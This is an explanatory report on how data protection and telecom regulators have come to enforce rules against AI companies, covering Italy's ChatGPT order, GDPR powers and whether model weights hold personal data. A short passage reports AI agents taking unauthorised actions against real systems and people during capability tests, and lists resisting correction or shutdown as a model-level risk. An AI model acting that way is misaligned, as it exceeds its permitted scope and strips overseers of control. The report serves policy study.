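# Telecom and data protection regulators as accidental AI enforcers

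## How privacy and telecom regulators came to deal with AI

Many countries have no public body dedicated to enforcing rules on artificial intelligence. When a chatbot there leaks its users' conversations, or an image generator produces sexual pictures of real people, a regulator created for another purpose usually steps in. Often it is the data protection authority, which enforces the country's law on the use of personal data. Elsewhere it is the telecom regulator, which licenses and supervises communications networks and services and in some countries also oversees online content. Legislators wrote most of these regulators' powers before chatbots were widely used. Between them, the two kinds of regulator have used those powers to fine AI companies, make them change their products and block some products.

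Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was early to act publicly against an AI company, using data protection law before the EU had an AI law in force. On 20 March 2023, news broke of a data breach at ChatGPT that affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later, the Garante issued an emergency order requiring ChatGPT's American developer, OpenAI, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's four findings: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for training its algorithms on that data, ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false, and nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them. OpenAI had 20 days to report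 how it had addressed these findings or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, according to the press release *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023). OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), it later made changes that the Garante demanded, and in March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the €15 million fine that had followed.

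### What the two kinds of regulator are for

A data protection authority exists to protect people against the misuse of information about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires each member state to have at least one. The law defines "personal data" as any information about an identifiable person, and "processing" covers nearly everything a company might do with it, from collecting it to deleting it. Much of an authority's work starts with complaints from individuals, which anyone can make free of charge. The authority must look into each complaint as far as is appropriate and report back within a reasonable time. It can also open a case on its own initiative, as the Garante did.

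The GDPR gives data protection authorities broad powers, which are listed in *CHAPTER VI*, a reprint of the relevant part of the law by Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD. An authority can demand any information it needs from a company, audit it, and enter its premises to inspect its equipment. If it finds a breach, it can reprimand the company, fine it, or order it to change its practice by a certain date, erase data, or stop sending data abroad. It can also ban the processing temporarily or permanently. The Garante chose a temporary limit. Such an order can take a chatbot offline because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type and, usually, their account details. A company that may not process the data of people in Italy can therefore hardly serve them.

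All of these orders go to the company that handles the data. The GDPR's list of powers does not include ordering internet providers to block a website, although a member state may give its authority extra powers. So the authority depends a good deal on the company being willing to comply, or having money or business in the country that it does not want to lose.

Nobody in government may tell an EU data protection authority how to decide a case. Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints its members, who serve for at least four years and can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify. Companies can challenge its decisions in court, and it publishes an annual report, which goes to parliament and the government. The state funds the authority, and the GDPR requires that funding to be sufficient. Arrangements vary outside the EU. The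 United States, home to the most prominent AI companies, has no national data protection authority. Tech Policy Press pointed out in *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* that the country therefore had no federal data protection regulator that could join a joint statement on AI deepfakes, which had 61 signatories from Albania to Uruguay.

When governments ended the state telephone monopolies and let competitors in, they set up telecom regulators to decide who could run a network and on what terms. The Digital Regulation Platform's *Regulatory governance and independence* (2020), a chapter of a handbook for regulators, calls licensing the cornerstone of the job. Regulators also approved prices, made operators connect calls to one another's networks, and settled disputes and customers' complaints. Many managed the radio spectrum as well. Governments later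 merged many of these bodies with their broadcasting regulators. About a third of telecom regulators worldwide were merged bodies in 2007, and more than 70% were by 2017. Broadcasting regulators had always dealt with content, so a merged regulator was likely to have some experience of judging what people see and hear.

The EU's telecom code gives regulators a strict version of the usual powers. A regulator can require operators to hand over information. If it finds that an operator has broken its operating conditions, it must give the operator a chance to reply, and can then order it to stop the breach and impose a penalty. After serious or repeated breaches, if milder measures have failed, it can bar the operator from providing its networks or services. If a breach poses an immediate and serious threat to public safety, security or health, the regulator can take interim measures before it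 reaches a final decision. These last up to three months and can be extended once, by up to three more.

These powers apply to firms that provide communications networks or services, which may not include a company that only sends its chatbot's answers over other firms' networks. But some national laws also let the authorities issue a blocking order, which requires network operators or app stores to stop people in the country from reaching a service. Unlike a privacy order, a blocking order can work without the foreign company's cooperation. The regulator only needs local operators, whose licences it supervises, to comply.

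That makes it more important whom a telecom regulator answers to. The EU code forbids regulators to seek or take instructions, allows only independent appeal bodies to overturn their decisions, and requires them to report publicly every year. According to the handbook, the regulator was independent of the ministry in its financing, structure and decisions in over 80% of countries by the end of 2018. Those figures rely on what countries report to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. A formally independent regulator can still be open to influence from ministers. The *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission Act 1998* gave Malaysia's regulator powers over "communications and multimedia activities", a phrase broad enough to cover much more than telephones, and contains a section on direction by the minister.

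### Models, weights and services

The Garante's order was about ChatGPT, which is an AI service, meaning a product through which people use a model. A developer makes a model by running a very large amount of text, images or other material through a program that keeps adjusting a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the program gets good at a task such as predicting the next word. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has them can copy them like any other file and, with a suitable program and enough computing power, run the model.

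A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and on which many products are built. The EU's 2024 AI Act made such models a legal category. Its definition, quoted in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), covers models that are general enough and competent across a wide range of tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The definition therefore applies to the model itself, whatever product it is used in.

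Suppose a developer trains a model and uses it to run its own chatbot on the web. A bank pays the developer for access to the same model so it can offer an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. The bank instructs the model to keep to banking, connects it to customer records, and puts its own name on the screen, so customers may never learn whose model it is. Changes to one service, such as an age check on the chatbot or tighter instructions at the bank, don't affect the other. But if the model learned in training to write working malicious software, it has that ability in both services, and the bank's instructions only make it harder to reach. A regulator that closed the chatbot would leave the bank's assistant running. If the developer had also published the weights, people elsewhere would be running copies on their own machines that neither company could change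 or withdraw.

### Risks in the data, the service and the model

Some AI risks arise at the data level, from collecting, storing or revealing information about identifiable people. Examples include the leak of ChatGPT conversations in March 2023 and training a model on personal details copied from websites without a legal basis.

A service-level risk comes from how a company offers an AI service and what the service delivers to its users. For example, a chatbot might talk about sex with a ten-year-old because nobody checked the child's age.

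Model-level risks come from what a trained model can do, and they carry over to every product built on it. Schwab and colleagues' examples are substantial help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

Sorted this way, the Garante's findings fall almost entirely at the first two levels. The missing notice and missing legal basis concerned data, and the missing age check concerned the service. ChatGPT's false statements about people are harder to place. The tendency to make things up comes from the model, but the Garante could act on it only because some of the false statements were about identifiable people, whose data the law requires companies to keep accurate. The Garante also seems to have understood that information in a model can't always be corrected like a record in a file.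 In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, which set the terms for lifting the order, it told OpenAI to let people have false information about them corrected, or erased where correction was technically impossible.

A single harm can also involve more than one level. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends, as Schwab and colleagues observe, on its training data and its developer's safety tuning, yet the images can appear wherever people can use the model. A regulator can make a particular service filter these images, but the underlying model can still generate them, so the next service built on it will need its own filter.

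Some risks from AI models appear before there is any service to regulate. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, and two developers each published accounts of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. These cases involved no customers, so there was nobody to complain to a privacy regulator.

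### Why these regulators came first

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, data protection law was already in force across the EU and its wording did not depend on any particular technology. The rule that a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data applies to a language model just as it does to a paper card index or a loyalty scheme. Data protection authorities had also already dealt with facial recognition and automated profiling. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, told members of the European Parliament in March 2026 that such authorities had been regulating AI through guidance and enforcement before the AI Act was final (Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*). His account may call for some caution because he was describing his own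 profession, but a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn took a similar view in Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026). He called the GDPR in practice the EU's first effective enforcement framework for AI, though he complained that authorities apply it unevenly across countries.

Authorities outside the EU took the same position. In October 2023 the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, resolved that existing privacy laws apply to generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) even while countries work on AI-specific laws, according to the IAPP's *How privacy and data protection laws apply to AI*.

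People also knew to take complaints about AI to data protection authorities. France's authority received at least five about ChatGPT, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, and a security researcher, Lukasz Olejnik, complained to Poland's that ChatGPT had made up details of his life. In 2023 there was no AI office to which either authority could refer these complaints. Chatbots also handle personal data, which these authorities regulate. They take in whatever users type, and their developers have usually trained them on text full of other people's personal details.

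Telecom regulators had a less certain legal basis for acting on AI. They supervise the networks that carry AI services to the public, which is a reason to involve them but does not by itself give them power over the services. The 2020 handbook warned that traditional regulators might lack the knowledge, the money or a clear legal mandate for subjects such as AI. Indian courts were then still deciding whether an old cinema law applied to online video, and the High Court of Karnataka had held in 2019 that it did not. The ITU's *GSR-25 Best Practice Guidelines* (2025) later urged governments to update regulators' mandates, adding that this "may require oversight of digital platforms, data governance or AI". This advice to legislators would hardly have been necessary if regulators everywhere already had the authority. Where a telecom regulator has moved quickly against an AI service, its content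 and blocking powers are a more likely explanation than its original telephone mandate.

Four in five of the governing bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped have mandates older than general-purpose AI. One drawback of these early mandates is that the duties tend to fall on whoever the older rules already covered. They apply far more often to companies that run services, platforms and buyers of AI than to the developers who train the models.

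A privacy or telecom regulator that takes action against an AI company has to use a statute written for some other problem. What legal grounds does it have to act if the statute never mentions AI and the developer has no office in the country? What have these regulators done with the cases they took up, and did the products change as a result? Can their staff evaluate a model, or only its privacy notice and sign-up page? Which dangers do they miss because those dangers involve neither personal data nor a communications service?

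## What makes a regulator an accidental AI enforcer

When the Garante stopped ChatGPT in March 2023, Italy had no AI law and no AI agency. It did have a privacy regulator whose general powers happened to fit the case. A regulator in that position is an accidental enforcer, which means that it meets three conditions:

- Legislators wrote the powers it uses for some purpose other than AI.
- No dedicated AI regulator, meaning a body created to supervise AI and given powers to enforce, is working in the country.
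- It has used coercive powers, such as a binding order, a fine or a block, against an AI company or service.

The word "accidental" describes how the law came to fit. The Garante itself knew perfectly well what it was doing.

A designated authority is an existing regulator to which a law has expressly given AI duties, as when a parliament puts its telecom regulator in charge of enforcing an AI act. From outside, it can look much like an accidental enforcer. A dedicated AI regulator is a new body, such as AESIA, the agency Spain set up to supervise AI.

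### Applying the conditions

A regulator can hold both old and new powers, so which it is using has to be judged case by case. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws, has a data protection commissioner whose 2023 regulations set conditions on the commercial use of AI. Schwab and colleagues found no other binding provisions on general-purpose AI in the United Arab Emirates. The commissioner is a privacy regulator but acts as a designated authority when enforcing those regulations, because they were written with AI in mind. France's privacy authority, the CNIL, is due to have both kinds of power. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), the French government chose it to supervise 15 areas of AI use under the EU's AI Act. If the CNIL fines an AI company under the GDPR instead, it is using powers that predate the AI Act.

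A dedicated AI regulator counts as working only if it exists and has enforcement powers. Kenya's Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner would have such powers, but as of July 2026 it existed only in a bill before a parliamentary committee. Institutes that test models and publish the results don't count either, because they generally cannot act on what they find. The definition includes this condition because, without a working AI regulator, a privacy fine against an AI company may be the only action any public body takes. Where there is a working regulator, the fine is part of an ordinary division of labour, much as a tax office and a financial supervisor may both pursue the same bank.

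Requiring coercion leaves out some regulators that have changed AI products by other means. Chile's national consumer agency issued a recommendation on AI transparency, which industry at first resisted. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. Another interviewee said that companies in Japan treat a ministry's guidance as mandatory. By excluding the Chilean agency and the Japanese ministries, the definition understates what older regulators do about AI. Its advantage is that a fine or an order leaves a dated document that anyone can check, whereas the Chilean change rests on one expert's account.

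### The institutions in twenty jurisdictions

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues, published as a working paper in August 2026, comes close to a complete list of the institutions involved. It covers the EU as a whole and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Germany, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers call these jurisdictions "AI middle powers". None is home to a developer of the most advanced models, but all have some influence over how people use and regulate those models.

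Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI, or a recognised type of it such as generative AI, or contained rules aimed at the particular risks of such models. This left 101 documents, from binding statutes to national strategies. The team extracted every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used a language model to draft most entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

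The researchers also recorded the 144 public bodies named in these documents. Governments had created 31 of them for AI. The other 113 were older bodies, of which 84 had since received a formal AI mandate and 29 did work that involved AI without such a mandate.

The largest groups were 53 ministries and departments, 33 sectoral regulators and 21 advisory bodies. Fifteen, about one in ten, were data protection authorities. Schwab and colleagues don't count telecom regulators separately, but presumably include them among the sectoral regulators. They count nine dedicated AI regulators, but they use the term more loosely than this report does, because only four of the 31 new bodies have enforcement powers: the Kenyan office, the EU's AI Office and two bodies in the United Arab Emirates.

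The 84 bodies with a formal mandate roughly correspond to designated authorities, although a mandate set out in a strategy paper is weaker than one in a law. The group of 29 comes nearest to accidental enforcers, but it is a poor estimate of their number. The researchers recorded the powers each body held on paper but not whether it had used them, so some of the 29 may never have acted against an AI company. They also recorded a body only if one of the 101 documents named it. The count would therefore miss a clear case of an accidental enforcer, such as a privacy regulator that fined a chatbot company under an old statute but was never mentioned in its country's AI documents.

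The mapping also leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and all rules on defence and national security. It covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes a regulator that deals solely with, say, automated credit scoring. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, and they warn against generalising from them. They used machine-assisted translation, with further checks, for documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean. They expect their findings to be out of date within months. Even so, the gap between 113 older bodies and 31 new ones is too wide for coding errors to explain.

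### Who received the job under the EU's AI Act

EU legislators now assign much of AI enforcement deliberately. The AI Act required each member state to name, by 2 August 2025, at least one market surveillance authority to check AI systems on the market, handle complaints and enforce the rules. Each state also had to name a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems. Governments could choose existing bodies or create new ones. In July 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommended that governments choose those authorities to oversee high-risk AI.

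Pinto examined the plans of the fourteen member states that had made them public by 23 July 2025, a week or so before the deadline. Nine had chosen their data protection authority as a market surveillance authority. Going by the bodies Pinto lists, nine had chosen their telecom regulator, and six had chosen both.

| | Telecom regulator chosen | Telecom regulator not chosen |
|---|---|---|
| **Data protection authority chosen** | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, Slovenia | Denmark, Latvia, Spain |
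| **Data protection authority not chosen** | Czech Republic, Germany, Lithuania | Italy, Poland |

Twelve of the fourteen therefore planned to use one or both. Some of the telecom regulators in the table also regulate other sectors. Finland's covers transport, and Germany's covers electricity, gas, post and railways.

Many of these choices were provisional. Only Denmark and Lithuania had put theirs into law by the deadline. The Bulgarian plan came from a minor party in parliament, and the German one from a draft that predated the 2025 federal election. The other thirteen member states, including France, had announced nothing. France later published a scheme with 17 market surveillance authorities, one of which is the CNIL.

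*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 72 bodies across the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as of September 2026. Two-thirds of these countries spread enforcement over existing regulators, such as privacy agencies, financial supervisors and telecom regulators. Eight concentrate it in one main body, including the telecom regulator in Austria and Belgium, the data protection authority in the Netherlands, and the purpose-built AESIA in Spain. The study does not sort the 72 bodies by type, so it gives no later figure to compare with Pinto's nine and nine.

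CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an undated law firm note, gives a far larger number, taken from the list that governments sent to the European Commission. The AI Act relies on the authorities that already police particular products, such as lifts and toys, to deal with AI inside those products, which is why Greece's recycling agency is an AI market surveillance authority. Privacy and telecom regulators are therefore a small minority of the EU's designated authorities, but they matter more than their number suggests because several countries have put one of them in charge.

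The Commission's AI Office, not national authorities, supervises the providers of general-purpose models, and only the Commission can fine them. CMS adds that if one company provides both a model and a product built on it, the AI Office supervises the product as well.

### Six hard cases

Malaysia fits the definition best. In January 2026 its communications regulator, created under a 1998 statute, restricted access to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people had used it to make sexual images of real people. Malaysia's National AI Office, set up in December 2024, coordinated policy and had no power to fine or block anyone. Ministers were preparing an AI bill. The communications regulator would stop being an accidental enforcer once such a law created a working AI regulator, or once it had used express powers over AI that the law gave it.

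**Brazil**'s data protection authority became an accidental AI enforcer in July 2024, when it ordered Meta to suspend the use of Brazilians' posts for training AI. The country's general AI bill, introduced in 2023, was still in committee on 30 July 2026, so the authority was still an accidental enforcer on that date. The version of the bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would make it a designated authority by putting it in charge of coordinating AI supervision. Brazil does have binding AI rules for narrower fields. For example, a 2026 resolution of its electoral court covers synthetic campaign material, and the court is a designated authority when it enforces that resolution.

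In 2021, South Korea's privacy commission fined the company behind Iruda, a chatbot trained on people's private messages. The country had no AI law then, so the commission was clearly an accidental enforcer. The AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026. According to Schwab and colleagues, South Korea and the EU are the only jurisdictions in their sample that have imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Act puts the science ministry in charge of enforcement, which makes the ministry a designated authority. South Korea still has no dedicated AI regulator, so the privacy commission remains an accidental enforcer when it uses privacy law against a chatbot.

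That result fairly describes the commission's legal position, because the Act did not rewrite the privacy powers the commission uses. The Act's rules for the largest models also apply to few of them. A model must have used more than 10^26 computing operations in training, and must also meet one test of whether it is state of the art and another of how severe its risks are. Another public body can now act, though, so a privacy case is no longer the only kind a Korean authority can bring.

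**Italy** is harder to classify. In 2023 the Garante met all three conditions. The Italian AI law of September 2025 then made the national cybersecurity agency the main market surveillance authority and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority, and left banking, securities and insurance to their existing supervisors. These are all older bodies given new duties, so they are designated authorities. The Garante received neither main role but kept its GDPR powers. If the cybersecurity agency were the only newcomer, the Garante would be in the same position as the Korean commission.

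In EU countries, whether a regulator is an accidental enforcer depends on which product it acts against, because the EU's AI Office, a dedicated AI regulator, supervises some products and not others. The AI Office has authority in Italy, and it supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI provides both the chatbot and the models behind it. The AI Act's fines for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2026. If the Garante repeated its 2023 order today, it would be acting alongside a dedicated regulator with power over the same company, and would no longer be an accidental enforcer. If an Italian firm had instead built a chatbot on another company's model, the AI Office would supervise the model and the cybersecurity agency would be the main authority for the chatbot. The Garante would still be an accidental enforcer in that case, because it would be using old powers over a product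 for which no dedicated AI regulator was responsible.

In **Germany**, the draft AI law names the telecom regulator, the Federal Network Agency, as the main market surveillance authority and creates a new independent chamber inside it for part of the work. The agency will not be an accidental enforcer, because once the law is in force, its power over AI will come from provisions written for that purpose. The federal and state data protection authorities can still become accidental enforcers, because they keep their GDPR powers and can use them against a chatbot whether or not the AI law gives them a role. The draft does not give them the main role, and they protested in a joint statement that this would be a "massive weakening of fundamental rights".

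AI enforcement by existing regulators may not be accidental in the United Kingdom, because successive governments have planned to rely on them. On 30 July 2026 the country had no general AI statute, and its AI Security Institute cannot penalise anyone. Schwab and colleagues mapped sixteen British documents, of which only the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 are binding law. Neither Act imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

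The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, is an accidental enforcer whenever it takes coercive action against an AI company under privacy law, even if government policy is to rely on such existing powers. The communications regulator, Ofcom, is harder to classify. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social media and search engines. But Schwab and colleagues counted some of its provisions as rules on general-purpose AI, and under their method a law in general terms qualifies only if its text expressly covers AI-generated material. Ofcom is closer to a designated authority when it uses those provisions against fake images on a social network, but it would be an accidental enforcer if it used the Act's general duties against a product that Parliament had not considered.

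## How data protection law reaches an AI model

A regulator whose statute never mentions AI needs a ground for jurisdiction over AI companies. For a data protection authority, that ground is the processing of personal data, so its power over a model depends on where personal data appears as a company builds and runs the model. European regulators largely agree that the GDPR covers collecting training data, training on it, and a chatbot's answers about people. They disagree about the finished model, particularly whether its weights can contain personal data.

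### Personal data and the controller

The GDPR's definition of personal data covers much more than names and addresses. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, gives the example of a library card number, which is personal data for anyone who can look up the holder in the library's database. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an authority considers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If nobody could link the information to a person by such means, it is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

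Most of the law's duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A company that handles data only on a controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. A developer that copies websites to train a model is the controller for that training. A bank that rents the model for a customer assistant decides why its customers' questions go into the model, so it is the controller for those questions. The developer may be the bank's processor, but if it also keeps the questions to improve its next model, it becomes a controller for that use because the purpose is its own.

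A controller needs a legal basis for each kind of processing. *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025) lists the six: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interest of the controller or another party. The controller must also tell people what it is doing with their data, collect no more than it needs and keep the data accurate. Stricter rules cover sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.

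### From the web page to the chatbot's answer

Suppose a rowing club's website gives its treasurer's home address, and a developer's software copies the page along with millions of others. Copying the page and training a model on it both count as processing personal data, even though the page was public. The developer therefore needs a legal basis, and it must inform the treasurer unless a narrow exception applies.

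The club's page might also mention that the treasurer is recovering from an operation, which is health data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. Read literally, that ruling would apply to almost any large copy of the web.

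When people use the chatbot, their questions often contain personal data, and so do answers that mention real people. The Hamburg authority fully accepts this, as other authorities do. A person can therefore ask the operator what data it holds about them in those questions and answers, and ask it to correct or erase that data.

### Does a finished model contain personal data?

In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position on AI models. The EDPB responded that December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion guides national authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it, but does not rule on any particular company.

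The EDPB rejected the idea that training always makes personal data anonymous. Models designed to reproduce a person's data, such as a speech generator fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate their voice, can never count as anonymous. Other models may still hold personal data in their weights in mathematical form. Such a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from the training set directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. This must hold for every person whose data the developer used, against any means that the developer or an outsider is reasonably likely to try.

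The result depends partly on who can access the model. A model that only a company's own staff can use faces fewer attackers than a public one. A filter that removes addresses from a chatbot's answers makes them harder to get by asking, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights from running the model without the filter. A developer that publishes its weights therefore has a harder case to make.

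Authorities should also look at how the developer tested the model against known attacks. One is membership inference, which tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Other tests check whether the model repeats its training text in its answers (regurgitation). The EDPB warned that good results are evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. The developer must prove that the model is anonymous. If its documents do not let an authority confirm this, the authority can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance without extracting anyone's data itself, so even an authority with few engineers can apply the rule.

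In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority concluded that a language model does not itself contain personal data. It argued that a model cuts text into short fragments and learns how they tend to follow one another. The model might split the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learn that "ller" often comes after "Mü". In the authority's view, such patterns describe the language and do not refer to any particular Mia Müller. The Court of Justice has treated identifiers such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but their function is to point to a particular device or car. The authority found nothing in the weights that points to a person in that way. Denmark's data protection authority had said in 2023 that a model as such contains no personal data.

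The Hamburg data protection authority knew that researchers had made models reproduce training data. It replied that the law counts only means of identification that are legal and don't take disproportionate effort. It argued that attacks on a model require expertise, that bypassing the model's protections may break German criminal law, and that nobody can tell a recovered record from an invented one without the training data, which developers seldom publish in full. Nasr and colleagues had put the cost of one large attack at 200 dollars. The authority said that this paid for the 25 million queries, but not for the skill and time involved or for comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

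### A model that recites a real address

If someone asks a chatbot where a rowing club's treasurer lives and it replies with her real address, both the EDPB and the Hamburg authority would treat the answer as personal data and hold the chatbot's operator responsible for it. An investigator would first have to find out where the address came from, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. It would help to repeat the question with search switched off and to check whether the club's page was in the training data.

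If the address did come from the model, the model fails the EDPB's test for anonymity, because it was trained on the treasurer's data and revealed it in answer to an ordinary question. Any company that stores a copy of the weights then holds her address, even a bank whose customers will never ask about her. On the Hamburg view, the weights still contain no personal data, so the treasurer can make the operator keep her address out of its answers but has no right to have it removed from the model.

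This case weakens much of the Hamburg authority's reasoning, because nobody attacked the model, spent much money or broke any law. The authority's remaining argument is that no fragment or weight refers to a person. That is true of each number taken alone, but it is also true of each number in a compressed photograph, and a photograph of the treasurer is still personal data. The authority rejects a similar comparison with encryption because no key can restore the whole training set. But the treasurer's complaint concerns one line of that set, which a simple question restored. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

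The Hamburg view is more convincing for the many people whose details appeared once in the training data and which the model cannot reproduce. The law firm VISCHER (2024) took an intermediate position, which fits the example best. In its view, a model contains only the few pieces of personal data that it memorised, usually because they occurred often in training, and a user needs the right question to retrieve them. Whether anyone is likely to ask that question depends on the application.

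### The legitimate interest test

A developer cannot ask everyone named on millions of web pages for consent, and it has no contract with the rowing club's treasurer. Legitimate interest is therefore the legal basis it is most likely to claim. The EDPB accepts that it can work for AI, provided the developer passes three steps:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
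2. The processing must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way of achieving it. If a model trained without personal data would do just as well, the developer fails here. The amount of data counts too.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

The third step is the hardest to predict because it depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. The treasurer published her address for club members, has no dealings with the developer and may not know that outsiders copy the site. A paragraph about training in the developer's privacy policy alone would not show that she should have expected this use of her address.

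The developer can improve its position by reducing the effect on the people whose data it uses. It could skip websites that object to copying, let people opt out without giving reasons, or wait between collecting the data and using it so that people have time to opt out. The EDPB also suggests replacing names and contact details with invented ones, which suits language models because a model can learn how people write addresses from a false one. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra protection. Even if the developer passes all three steps, people keep a right to object. If they do, the developer must stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh their interests.

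Some critics think this leaves companies unsure how to comply. Barczentewicz complains in *The EDPB's AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform* that the opinion gives developers a long list of things to attempt but no assurance that any of it will be enough. He would prefer authorities to publish clear conditions under which they promise not to act. He is right that the opinion names no set of measures that would suffice. But the Irish authority had asked about models in general, and it would have been hard to write a list that suited every model. National authorities could still publish such conditions for particular kinds of model.

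### If the training was unlawful

An unlawfully trained model can end up in many products. According to the EDPB, how the original breach affects the operators of those products depends on whether the model still contains personal data and who is using it.

When a developer itself runs a model it trained unlawfully on personal data, authorities should decide case by case whether the later use is unlawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run its chatbot, the earlier breach can count against it. An order to delete the unlawfully used data would in principle stop the developer from using that data in the chatbot.

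A bank that runs another company's model is responsible for its own processing, and the EDPB expects it to make an appropriate check before using the model. The bank should ask where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach of data protection law. It would struggle to claim it didn't know about a published ruling against the developer. The check should be more thorough where the risks to people are greater.

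If the developer can show that a model trained unlawfully on personal data is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not affect later users, such as a bank. The authority can still punish the developer for the training, and the bank must still follow the GDPR when it puts its customers' data into the model. The Hamburg DPA reaches the same result for every language model, whether or not the developer has shown that it is anonymous. So whether the bank needs to look into the training depends on whether the model's weights contain personal data.

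### Powers and duties

Data protection authorities can use their general GDPR powers on AI companies, from demanding information to imposing fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. An authority can ask for records of where the training data came from and how the developer tested the model, and can inspect the data and equipment. If it finds a breach, it can suspend the training or running of a chatbot, and order the company to correct false information about someone or answer a person's request to see or erase their data.

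The power to order erasure can extend to the model. According to the EDPB, an authority would normally order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is impossible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if this is proportionate. It should weigh the seriousness of the breach, the number of people affected and the cost, and consider whether retraining the model would be enough. The EDPB's ChatGPT task force, quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, rules out technical impossibility as an excuse, so a developer gains little by arguing that nobody knows how to remove one person from a model.

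Some duties apply before anything goes wrong. If processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, the controller must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks and how it will address them. Data protection by design requires it to build in safeguards from the start, for example by filtering personal details out of the training text. Ireland's Data Protection Commission also discusses products with companies before launch, as its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes, but companies take part voluntarily.

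"Rights and freedoms" covers more than privacy. In its guidance on weighing interests, the EDPB mentions discrimination in hiring, harm to mental health, and the use of models for deepfakes, disinformation and phishing. An authority can therefore consider many harms that have little to do with a leak of personal data, but only as part of a case about processing personal data. The opinion does not cover models trained without personal data.

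### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) also apply to AI when it involves processing personal data. They differ from the GDPR in how easily a developer can justify training on that data and in how much a violation can cost.

| | EU (GDPR) | Brazil (LGPD) | South Korea (PIPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main lawful grounds for training** | Consent or legitimate interest | Consent or legitimate interest, but legitimate interest cannot justify using sensitive data | Consent, or a legitimate interest that clearly outweighs the person's rights; pseudonymised data for research and statistics |
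| **Reach over foreign firms** | Firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there | Firms that process or collect data in Brazil, or offer goods or services to people there | No general clause in the Act; the regulator applies it to foreign firms that serve people in South Korea |
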